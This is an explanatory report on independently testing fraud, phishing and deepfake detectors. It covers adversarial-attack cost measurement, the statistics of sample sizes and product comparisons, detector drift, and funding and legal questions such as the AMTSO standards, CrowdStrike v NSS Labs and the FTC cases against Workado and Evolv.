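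Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make an economic argument. A company can harden a model against deliberate attacks, but hardened models are expensive to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary items. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *a* the share of items that are deliberate attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. If all mistakes cost the same and every attack fools the ordinary model, hardening breaks even, before training costs, when

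$$z = A \times a$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of items are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need hardened models.

The conclusion is less persuasive for fraud, phishing and deepfake detectors, which exist because of attackers. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraud model is more likely to be attacked than a model used only inside a company, and that a mistake exploited by a criminal can cost far more than an ordinary one. If an exploited mistake costs ten times as much, hardening is still worthwhile under their model in the same example as long as it reduces accuracy by no more than 8.7 points.

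The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. A bank that discovers a missed fraud knows its detector failed but often can't tell whether the criminal was lucky, used an old trick or had practised on a similar product. Still, the objection is a good reason not to judge products solely by the most sophisticated attack a laboratory can devise.

Testers can avoid having to settle what criminals do by measuring the money, time and expertise each attack requires. If they give the attacking team a realistic budget and let it choose its own methods, a cheap attack will count for more than an elaborate one that works equally well. The commercial image tools that Kim and colleagues used are inexpensive and need little expertise. An attack that takes a specialist three months may matter to a bank that handles very large transfers, but probably not to a shoe shop.

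The number of tries an attacker needs is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few tries as possible. The winning team needed 320 tries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. If each try is nearly free and a specialist's day costs $1,000, the third-placed team's attack may well have been cheaper. Research papers rarely give enough information to make this comparison. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

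### A workable test

A test organisation could measure the cost of attacking a product in six steps.

1. State the threat model. The tester publishes the attacker's goal, knowledge, tries, feedback, money and time before the test begins, along with a definition of success. An attack succeeds only if it passes the whole product and still serves its purpose. For phishing, that means the altered page must still deceive people, which most earlier research neglected to check. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang ran two studies with 470 people to examine how users perceive such pages.

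2. Freeze the product. The vendor can't change the version, settings or threshold during the attack. Automatic learning and limits on repeated attempts stay on, because customers have them too, but the vendor's staff can't step in. The tester also runs legitimate items through the product at the same settings. Otherwise a vendor could do well by blocking nearly everything.

3. Give an independent team a fixed budget. It works with test accounts, its own money and people who have agreed to take part. Every product faces the same budget. Since attackers improve with practice, a product tested last could look weaker than it would have done if tested first, so the tester should use several teams and vary the order.

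4. Record every try and its cost, including failures. If the team never gets past the product for a particular target, the tester counts that target as unbeaten at the full budget and doesn't drop it from the results.

5. Let the vendor patch the product. The tester gives the vendor full details in confidence and a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to respond. The public sees the success rates and costs but not the methods, which could help criminals.

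6. Repeat the test. The team first tries its old attacks on the patched product, then receives a new budget to look for others. The tester also measures the false alarm rate again, in case the patch works by blocking more legitimate items.

For the fourth step, the tester can calculate the cost of an attack as

$$C = E + wH + cN$$

Here *E* is what the team spends on tools and accounts, *H* is the hours it works, *w* is an hourly wage, and *N* is the number of tries at a cost of *c* each. The wage is partly a guess because criminals' earnings vary, so the tester should also publish the hours and let readers apply their own wage. RAID shows why labour matters, because Eddoubi and colleagues ran their main attack in eight hours on a single data-centre chip, but that time excludes their own work and the retraining of some of the detectors.

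The tester should report how often attacks succeed with different amounts of computing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that more computing made attacks more successful, but with diminishing returns. Where the gains level off, testing only with a large amount of computing would not show how little the attacker needed.

After a patch, a test should do more than repeat the old attacks. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, retrained five deepfake detectors on images altered by known attacks. When the attacker used the same detector design and the images came from the same collection as the training data, the attacks' average success rate fell from 85.7% to between 16% and 32%, depending on the retraining method. On images from a different collection, attacks succeeded 53% to 56% of the time before retraining and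 48% to 66% afterwards. Some retrained detectors were therefore easier to fool on these images than before, although all remained about as accurate on unaltered images. A vendor that tested its patch only on the original collection would have reported a large improvement.

### Two products that change places

Suppose a tester runs this procedure on two hypothetical identity checks and records the share of targets that the team beats at each spending limit. The first attempt on each target costs about $1 and uses a standard fake, as a fixed test would. If *G* is what a criminal gains from a success and *F(B)* is the success rate at limit *B*, the criminal's average profit per target is at least

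$$G \times F(B) - B$$

It may be higher, because a criminal who succeeds early doesn't spend the full amount. The last two columns assume a gain of $20,000.

| Spending limit per target | Success against A | Success against B | Profit against A | Profit against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 6% | $399 | $1,199 |
| $50 | 5% | 10% | $950 | $1,950 |
| $200 | 20% | 15% | $3,800 | $2,800 |
| $1,000 | 60% | 22% | $11,000 | $3,400 |
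| $5,000 | 85% | 30% | $12,000 | $1,000 |

A fixed test would show only the first row, where Product A detects 98% of attacks and Product B detects 94%. Product A remains ahead at a limit of $50, but Product B is ahead at $200. At $1,000, criminals beat Product A nearly three times as often as Product B.

The better choice depends on what the buyer is protecting. If a success is worth $500, the criminal's best option in the table is one cheap attempt, which earns an average profit of $9 against Product A and $29 against Product B. A shop with many small payments should therefore prefer Product A, provided the false alarm rates are similar. A bank protecting $20,000 transfers should prefer Product B, because the criminal's best option in the table earns $3,400 per target against Product B and $12,000 against Product A.

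These costs apply only if the criminal attacks every target from scratch. Suppose instead that a crew spends $5,000 finding a method that gets past Product B, then reuses it on other targets for $10 each. Over 500 targets, the average cost is about $20, and Product B loses its advantage until the vendor patches it. A tester can check for this by trying each successful method on new targets and reporting the cost of the first success separately from the cost of repeating it.

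## How many samples does a test need, and how soon does its result expire?

Every rate in a test report is an estimate from a limited number of items, and it applies to one version of a product tested against the attacks of one period. A product that detects 95% of 40 fakes could have a true detection rate well below 90%. The same result on 40,000 varied fakes would be precise, but it could be badly out of date within months if criminals switched to a new generator.

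### What a test with no errors shows

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on *n* legitimate items. If its true false alarm rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact limit, which has a simple approximation:

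$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for tests with more than about 30 items. Drug safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

To show that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 legitimate items without a single false alarm. With one false alarm the requirement rises to about 4,700 items, and with two to about 6,300. Requiring no false alarms in 3,000 items is also harsh, because a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 78% of such tests. For that detector to pass about 80% of the time, the tester would need about 19,500 items and a rule that allows up to 12 false alarms.

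When a test does find errors, the usual 95% margin around a measured rate *r* is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty with every test of a language model. The formula is unreliable when there are only a few errors, so the table uses exact limits for those rows. The tests in the table come from earlier sections, and both methods are applied as if every item were independent.

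| Test | Result | 95% limits on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| TruthScan, genuine pictures in VendorBench-100 | 0 of 21 flagged | below 13% |
| Reality Defender, fakes in VendorBench-100 | 66 of 79 flagged | 75% to 92% |
| AV-Comparatives certification, at the pass mark | 85% of 275 phishing links blocked | 81% to 89% |
| Microsoft 365, legitimate email | 5 of 376 flagged | 0.4% to 3.1% |
| Eight filters in VBSpam, March 2026, legitimate email | 0 of 845 flagged | below 0.35% |
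| Microsoft 365, phishing email | 0 of 3,704 missed | below 0.08% |

A product near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance. In the test with 275 links, a product that really blocks 82% of phishing sites would reach the 85% mark about one time in ten, and one that really blocks 88% would miss it about one time in 17. A filter with no false alarms in VBSpam could also still block legitimate email. If its true false alarm rate were at the upper limit, a company that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a month would lose about 350 of them.

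### Why related items count for less

Spam often arrives in bursts of near-copies. *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review March 2026* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes one campaign whose subject lines differed only in a ticket number. A filter that recognises one of these emails will probably recognise the rest, so the tester learns very little from the hundredth copy.

Suppose the items come in groups of *m*. Each result has variance *σ*², and any two results in the same group have correlation *ρ*. The correlation is 0 if results within a group are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The variance of a group's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

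$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Independent items would give *mσ*² alone. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of items by it gives the equivalent number of independent items. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) uses the same factor to plan surveys of animals that live in herds.

Virus Bulletin gives no campaign sizes for the 3,704 phishing emails that Microsoft 365 stopped. Assume, for illustration, that they came in campaigns of 50 with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the emails are worth about 145 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.08% to about 2%. Other assumptions give very different limits:

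| Emails per campaign | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.44% | 0.81% |
| 50 | 0.48% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 7.8% | 15% |

Real campaigns also vary in size, which increases the design effect. Stevenson gives a version of the formula for unequal groups. If campaigns average 50 emails with a standard deviation of 50, the design effect roughly doubles and the limit rises to about 4%.

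The tester can't estimate the correlation from a filter that misses nothing, because all its results are the same, but could estimate it from weaker products' misses on the same mail. Figures from language model tests suggest that 0.5 is high but possible. Miller calculated standard errors (the typical size of the random error in a score) with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, which implies a correlation of very roughly 0.5. On a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, the figures imply about 0.3.

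Collecting more emails from the same campaigns hardly helps. Ten times as many emails from the same 74 campaigns would raise the equivalent number of independent emails from 145 to only 148, whereas ten times as many campaigns would raise it to about 1,450. Similarly, more videos of the same people add little to a deepfake test. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) used two collections with more than 10,000 videos each, but each collection shows only about 200 people. A test report should therefore give the number of campaigns, people or generators alongside the number of items.

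### What it takes to say that one product is better

Two products should face the same items, because some items are harder than others and a product can win simply by getting an easier set. Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. If *S*_A and *S*_B are the standard errors of the two scores and *c* is the correlation between the products' results on each item, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

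$$S_{A-B} = \sqrt{S_A^2 + S_B^2 - 2c\,S_A S_B}$$

A tester would need about 4,700 independent items for each product, with different items for each, to distinguish a detection rate of 99% from one of 99.5% four times in five. If both products were tested on the same items, about 1,600 would be enough, provided the better product missed nothing that the other caught.

When verdicts are yes or no, only the items on which two products disagree show which is better. If the products are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. In March, Rspamd Premium wrongly flagged four of the 845 legitimate emails and Bitdefender flagged none. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that Rspamd Premium raises more false alarms. Yet those four emails lowered its score by 2.35 points, and without them it would have passed the 98 points needed for an award.

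The result for the two Microsoft 365 add-ons in May was stronger. Elpha Secure missed one of 108 spam messages and Coro missed nine. Their disagreements split 8–0 in Elpha Secure's favor if both missed the same message, or 9–1 if they didn't. If the products were equally good, splits this uneven would occur about 1% and 2% of the time, respectively. Even so, Coro came out ahead in August. The calculation treats the messages as independent, but Coro's misses may have come from a few campaigns that didn't recur.

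Comparing more products creates more chances to find a difference that isn't real. The ten products in the March test make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the tester accepted a 5% risk of error per pair, about two pairs would appear to differ by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every pair, including those a user might not have planned to report. One of its methods, Holm's, first compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by the number of pairs, here 0.11%. If that passes, it compares the next smallest with 5% divided by 44, and so on. The most convincing of the 45 comparisons therefore needs a split of at least 11–0, rather than the 6–0 that would be enough for a single planned comparison.

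Bitdefender missed three phishing emails in March, NoSpamProxy four and FortiMail eight. Even if FortiMail's misses included all three of Bitdefender's, the two products would differ on only five emails, all in Bitdefender's favor. That is too few for the test to rank the three products on phishing.

### How quickly detectors lose accuracy

Richings and colleagues, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained a deepfake detector on videos from a collection released in August 2024. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in that collection's test set but 64.2% of those in a version of the collection generated in April 2025. They describe the interval as six months, although the dates are eight months apart. About half of the newer fakes were animated from a single photograph, a type the older collection didn't contain, so the drop reflects a new method as well as better versions of old ones.

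On social media the decline was slower. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on about 21,700 images from X that users had flagged as misleading, half of them AI-generated. Between early 2023 and late 2025 every model's detection rate fell, while false alarm rates stayed fairly stable. The researchers warn that general-purpose models may have been trained on some of the test images. Older images have had more time to enter training data, which could exaggerate the decline.

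Phishing detectors seem to age more slowly, at least in research. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained simple models on web addresses from one year and tested them on later addresses. The table converts some of these results into a monthly loss, assuming a steady decline.

| Detector | Detection rate, old attacks | Detection rate, new attacks | Approximate gap | Time to lose 5 points |
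|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video detector (Richings and colleagues) | 98.7% | 64.2% | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| RINE, images (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30 months | 4 months |
| B-Free, images (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 30 months | 5 months |
| Gemma 3, images (Chrysidis and colleagues) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 30 months | 8 months |
| Phishing addresses (Fernando and Komninos) | 78.4% | 68.9% | 3 years | 19 months |

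The decline is uneven. One of Fernando and Komninos's models, trained on 2016 data, caught 56% of phishing addresses from 2019 and 66% of those from 2021, so differences between the collections matter as well as age. Other phishing studies also disagree about how much performance falls. *HTMLPhish* (2019) reports that accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on fresh pages and concludes that the detector could go at least two months without retraining, although its error rate had more than tripled. *PP3D* (2025) reports that its scam-page detector still caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

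*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) helps explain why the rates differ so much. It tested whether deepfake detectors' scores gradually became less reliable as generators became newer. The effect of time disappeared once the researchers controlled for how well each detector recognised the generator. A detector can therefore remain reliable for a year and then fail when a popular new generator appears.

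Fraud detection is harder to measure because it takes time to learn which cases were fraud, and the fraud rate changes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The fraud rate also fell, which could explain part of the drop. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately to avoid mistaking a lower fraud rate for worse detection.

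A detector can age in this way while its AUC stays high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector whose threshold was set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although the AUC never fell below 0.9986. A buyer could catch the rise to 0.62% by running the detector on 1,000 legitimate items each month and investigating if it flags four or more. That many flags would occur in about 2% of months at the intended rate, fewer than half at 0.35%, and 87% at 0.62%.

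### Leaked items and product updates

A vendor whose detector runs on its own servers receives a copy of every item the tester submits. If the vendor trains on those items, its score will be too high when a later test reuses them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of new attacks and all of the leaked ones. If a quarter of the attacks in the next test have leaked, it will score 25% + 75% × 80% = 85%, enough to reach a pass mark of 85%.

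The tester can check for leaks by holding back a random half of each round's items, then running the product on both halves in the next round. If the product does much better on the half it has already received, the vendor has probably trained on those items, or the product has stored its earlier verdicts. In either case, the tester should discard the used items.

The held-back items also help separate changes in the product from changes in the attacks. Suppose the detection rate rises from 90% in March to 94% in June. If the June version also catches 94% of the unused March items, the product has probably improved. If it catches only 90% of them, the June attacks were probably easier. Without this check, a tester who happened to collect easier attacks could miss an update that made the product worse.

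### When to test again

*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that companies often retrain their models on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated policy works better. The evidence on retesting is no stronger, but the measured declines support a rough rule. If a buyer can tolerate a loss of five percentage points, a deepfake detector needs a new test about every three months, and also within a few weeks of the release of a widely used generator. A fixed schedule alone would have missed most of the drop that Richings and colleagues found. Phishing filters decline more slowly, so six months is a cautious interval, with an earlier test if a new type of lure becomes common. Fraud detectors need a monthly check of the false alarm rate and a fuller test as verdicts arrive.

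Commercial products may become outdated more slowly than these research models because vendors keep updating them, but any major update should prompt a new test, even if the last test was recent.

Each new test must be large enough to detect the loss the buyer cares about. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%, a tester needs about 430 independent fakes in each round. If the fakes come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 3.7 and the tester needs about 1,600. A tester who can't test that many every three months could run a smaller test of the newest generators each quarter and a full one once a year, as long as each quarterly report states how large a drop the smaller test could have missed.

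## Who should run the tests, who should pay, and what would make vendors take part?

If a detector needs a new test every few months, someone has to keep paying for the tests. The vendor usually pays now, which gives it some say over whether a test takes place, what it covers and who sees the result.

Buyers rarely pay for tests because each gains too little. Suppose a good test of fraud detectors costs $300,000, and choosing the better product saves a typical company $2,000 a year. No single company would pay for the test, although 1,000 of them would together save $2 million a year. Once someone publishes the result, companies that paid nothing can use it too.

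### Who pays now, and what can go wrong

| Who pays | What the payer can influence | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors, through entry fees | Whether to enter, and sometimes whether to leave | Weak products stay away or withdraw after a bad result |
| One vendor, for a review of its own product | The features tested, the timing and often publication | The test suits the product, and the public sees only wins |
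| Readers, by subscription | Which markets are worth covering | Few people see the results, and the laboratory may also sell services to vendors |
| A government | The scope, the pass marks and whether to name products | The test fits the agency's own needs and can end with its budget |
| A charity | The topic and how long the work lasts | The test stops when the grant does |

Commissioned reviews are common even at laboratories that also run comparisons. AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists scam-detector reviews that Trend Micro and McAfee commissioned, alongside the laboratory's quarterly anti-phishing comparisons. AV-Comparatives labels the commissioned reviews, so readers know who paid, but they can't tell whether a vendor ordered other reviews and kept them private.

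A vendor can make an average product look good by keeping failed tests private, even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attacks and the pass mark is 93% in a test with 200 independent attacks. The filter will pass about 9% of the time by luck, so a vendor that commissions five such tests has a nearly 40% chance of at least one pass to advertise.

Subscriptions give vendors less control. NSS Labs, an American testing company, sold its comparative reports to users and vendors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*. But it also ran private tests that vendors paid for. A vendor and its competitors might reasonably wonder whether buying a private test would help the vendor in the public one.

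Grants avoid that suspicion, though researchers may still depend on vendors for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluations of AI models in Africa, treats a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls while it lasts. It treats free credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them. An academic who tests deepfake detectors through free accounts is in a similar position.

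### A pooled fund

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. This gave agencies an incentive to rate favorably, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI companies create the same incentive when they choose and pay their own evaluators.

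Under one proposal, companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of the results. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Evaluators could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

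The researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger market for it. But the design deals with the main weakness of vendor fees, that an unhappy vendor can take its money elsewhere. There are also precedents. Drug companies pay fees that support the US regulator's review of their medicines, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

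Both of those schemes rest on law. No comparable law makes vendors of fraud, phishing or deepfake detectors pay, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary funds depend on companies' goodwill. Large buyers may be a better first source of funding. A group of banks could share the cost of hiring a laboratory that sells nothing to the vendors. The banks would then choose attacks relevant to themselves, so the tests might not suit a small online shop.

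### What AMTSO requires

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit body whose members include vendors and laboratories. It checks whether public tests followed its rules. Most of these tests concern malware, but AMTSO has also registered Artifact Security's test of email filters.

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires laboratories to notify vendors between five working days and two months before a test. The laboratory's plan must explain the test's purpose, methods and scoring, and where the attacks come from. Its report must disclose product versions, funding and conflicts of interest.

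A vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge. It may then check the laboratory's configuration of its product and publish comments on the results. In return, it must disclose any important difference between the tested version and the one customers receive. This rule targets "golden samples", versions a vendor prepares specially for a test.

These are rules about procedure, and AMTSO warns that they do not "assure the accuracy of test results". The standard doesn't require a minimum number of attacks, a false alarm test or attackers who adapt. It also lets laboratories offer previews and disputes only to clients who buy consultancy, if they disclose this. Suppose two products each miss 20 of 500 attacks. If only one vendor can dispute its misses and it gets five reclassified as catches, its score rises from 96% to 97%, while the other stays at 96%.

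The standard also lets the laboratory decide whether a vendor may withdraw. AMTSO (2025) describes a test by the laboratory MRG Effitas in which Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to be left out of the report. MRG Effitas agreed, even though the dispute phase had ended, and AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with version 1.3 of its standard. AMTSO doesn't give Trend Micro's score, and the objection may have been sound. But any vendor allowed to withdraw that late can see its result before deciding, so Virus Bulletin's ban on withdrawal is a better rule.

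AMTSO's public register doesn't prevent failures from being hidden. Private tests fall outside the scheme, and under the 2019 standard AMTSO removes a test's details from its website if the laboratory never publishes it. A register that kept abandoned tests would let buyers see how many tests were run for each success.

A confirmation from AMTSO also doesn't mean that the vendors agreed to their products' settings. In AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), only two of the eight vendors became participants, but the test still complied.

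### What laboratory accreditation adds

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Accreditation bodies use it to assess whether a laboratory has suitable staff, equipment, methods and records, and whether it works impartially. AMTSO's check covers a single test, while accreditation covers the kinds of test the laboratory has applied for. A buyer therefore needs to read the scope of the accreditation, since a laboratory accredited for testing face checks may not be accredited for testing phishing filters.

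Accreditation is good evidence that a laboratory can carry out its method properly, but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the method supports the claim someone wants to make. A laboratory could measure perfectly how often a detector recognises fakes from 2019, and the result would still be little evidence of how well it recognises fakes made this year.

Kalkar and colleagues also recommend proficiency tests, in which an outside body gives evaluators a problem whose answer it already knows, sometimes without telling them it is a test. For deepfake detectors, the body could send several laboratories the same fixed version of a detector. If one laboratory reported a detection rate of 95% and another 70%, buyers would know that a detector's score depended as much on the laboratory as on the product.

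### Can a vendor forbid testing?

Many software licences restrict testing. CrowdStrike, which sells computer security software, went to court over such restrictions in 2017. It had hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, but was unhappy with the work. Among other things, the tests had classed legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

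NSS Labs then planned a public test. CrowdStrike refused to take part and blocked NSS Labs from buying Falcon, so NSS Labs got the product through another company. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* quotes NSS Labs' position that a product "good enough to sell to the public" is good enough to test. CrowdStrike cut Falcon off from its online service before the test ended. It also sued NSS Labs and asked the court to stop the company from publishing the results at a large security conference a few days later.

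In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused CrowdStrike's request. Its contract with CrowdStrike barred NSS Labs from using confidential information in a public test, but the judge was not convinced that NSS Labs had done so. CrowdStrike's licence with the company that supplied Falcon to NSS Labs forbade "any competitive analysis" and use by outsiders. But the judge saw no evidence that NSS Labs knew of those terms, and noted that any breach would have been by the supplier.

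The judge also thought the public interest strongly favoured publication, and cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop a customer from assessing a product's performance. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could say so publicly.

NSS Labs published a score of 74.17% for Falcon, while three newer rivals scored above 99%. In May 2019 it retracted the result and apologised, Dark Reading reports, saying that the test was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on Falcon's ability to block attacks. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell how much it was due to new evidence and how much to a wish to end the lawsuits.

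The ruling gives testers only limited support, because it was a preliminary decision about whether to block publication and didn't settle whether a ban on testing is valid. A laboratory that has read the licence also can't argue that it didn't know the terms. CrowdStrike's terms still prohibit customers from "competitive benchmarking" and from publishing performance data. Customers may compare products for their own use, but they can't share the results, so many companies could end up running the same comparison.

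Vendors have good reasons for such clauses. A wrongly configured product can look useless, and a competitor can design a comparison it is sure to win. Vendors of fraud and deepfake detectors also have reason to fear that criminals will pose as testers to practise evading detection. But none of these reasons requires a veto. A licence could allow publication if the tester identifies itself, lets the vendor check the configuration, prints the vendor's reply and keeps effective evasion methods private. AMTSO's rules already include the configuration check and the right to comment, and they forbid participants from interfering with the use of legally obtained products.

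NSS Labs objected to those rules too. In 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow the new standard. It argued that advance notice let vendors prepare for a test, and that vendors could outvote the laboratories within AMTSO. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims in 2019, partly because the standard was voluntary and ESET had voted against it. The judge allowed NSS Labs to try again, but it dropped the case, according to SearchSecurity.

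The objection to advance notice has some merit, but it matters less if the laboratory announces the kinds of attack and the rules, keeps the attacks themselves secret, and obtains the product as an ordinary customer would.

### Protecting outside researchers

A university researcher who finds a weakness in a detector may have no legal department. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who probe AI models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules or close their accounts.

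The rules for testing a deepfake detector could be fairly simple. Researchers would use their own accounts and the faces or voices of people who had consented. They would report serious weaknesses privately to the vendor before publishing, with a deadline so that the vendor couldn't delay publication indefinitely.

Fraud detection is harder because a vendor can't give permission on behalf of everyone involved. A researcher who tests with fake payments affects the shop, its bank and the card network. All of them would have to agree, or the researcher would need a separate test system. A vendor's promise also doesn't protect researchers from prosecution, so those who imitate criminals may need a legal exemption.

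### Procurement, insurance and liability

Large buyers can make testing a condition of sale. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that organisations include independent evaluation in procurement, limited to their intended use of the product. A bank could require vendors to enter a particular test and to let the bank publish the results and cancel the contract if the product did much worse than promised. Vendors that refuse most tests may accept one if a large contract depends on it.

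Governments can do this on a bigger scale. In September 2026 California passed a law under which a state agency will recognise qualified AI evaluators, but the law doesn't require anyone to use them. The state could create some demand for them by buying only detectors that a recognised evaluator has tested.

Insurers have a similar interest. A company that insures 1,000 businesses against payment fraud would gain from the $300,000 test that no single business would buy. It could pay for the test, then charge lower premiums to customers who use the better products. Kalkar and colleagues expect insurers to use evaluators' findings when deciding on cover for AI risks, but give no example of an insurer doing this for detectors. An insurer could also compare claims from customers who use different products, if it allowed for how often criminals attack each customer.

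Liability would work more directly by making the vendor share the losses its mistakes cause. The vendor usually knows more about its detector's weaknesses than the buyer does, but the buyer or its customers bear most of the loss. A vendor that had to refund half the loss from every fraud its detector missed would have a strong reason to find out how often that happens.

A vendor that paid for missed scams would have a reason to block too many payments, unless it also paid for false alarms. False alarms are harder to count, so the contract would need a method such as releasing a random sample of flagged payments to see how many were legitimate. Laws that make banks refund scam victims give banks a reason to demand better evidence, but they affect vendors only if the banks pass on that demand or the loss.

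### The Workado and Evolv cases

Advertising law applies even when no buyer has asked for a test. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against two sellers of AI detection products. Neither product detects fraud, phishing or deepfakes, but the sellers' claims were similar to those made for products that do.

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado had said its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

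Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons at the entrances of schools and other buildings. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports the FTC's allegation that Evolv advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, and as more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. According to DataGuidance, the scanners missed weapons several times and flagged harmless objects. GRC Report's *FTC Cracks Down on Evolv Technologies Over Misleading AI Security Claims* describes one missed weapon, a knife that was later used to stab a student. When Evolv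 made the scanners more sensitive, they raised more false alarms over items such as laptops and water bottles.

The settlement, announced in November 2024, bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and from misrepresenting test results. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, supported the complaint but opposed the cancellation right. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* records that Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

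Workado's case suggests that a high score on one kind of material doesn't justify a general claim, which matters to a vendor that tests its voice detector on studio recordings and sells it to call centres. Evolv's customers were institutions, so sellers can't assume that the FTC cares only about individual consumers. Because the Evolv order covers test results, a vendor that does well on one part of a test and fails another should be careful how it announces the good result.

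The orders don't specify how many items a test needs or whether an outsider must run it, so a vendor's own test could qualify as competent and reliable evidence. The FTC also acts late. Some of the schools had signed their contracts more than two and a half years before the settlement. The threat of a case gives vendors a reason to keep evidence for their claims, but it won't help a buyer work out which of two honest vendors has the better detector.

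### Named or anonymous results

Anonymous results, like those of the first US identity rally, may attract more vendors, and they don't show criminals which product is weakest. They can also be enough for a regulator who wants to know how a whole market performs. Kalkar and colleagues would give an evaluator's full findings to regulators and courts, and mainly anonymous totals to the public. Companies would get full findings on their own systems, which would help a company check a product it already has but not choose between products.

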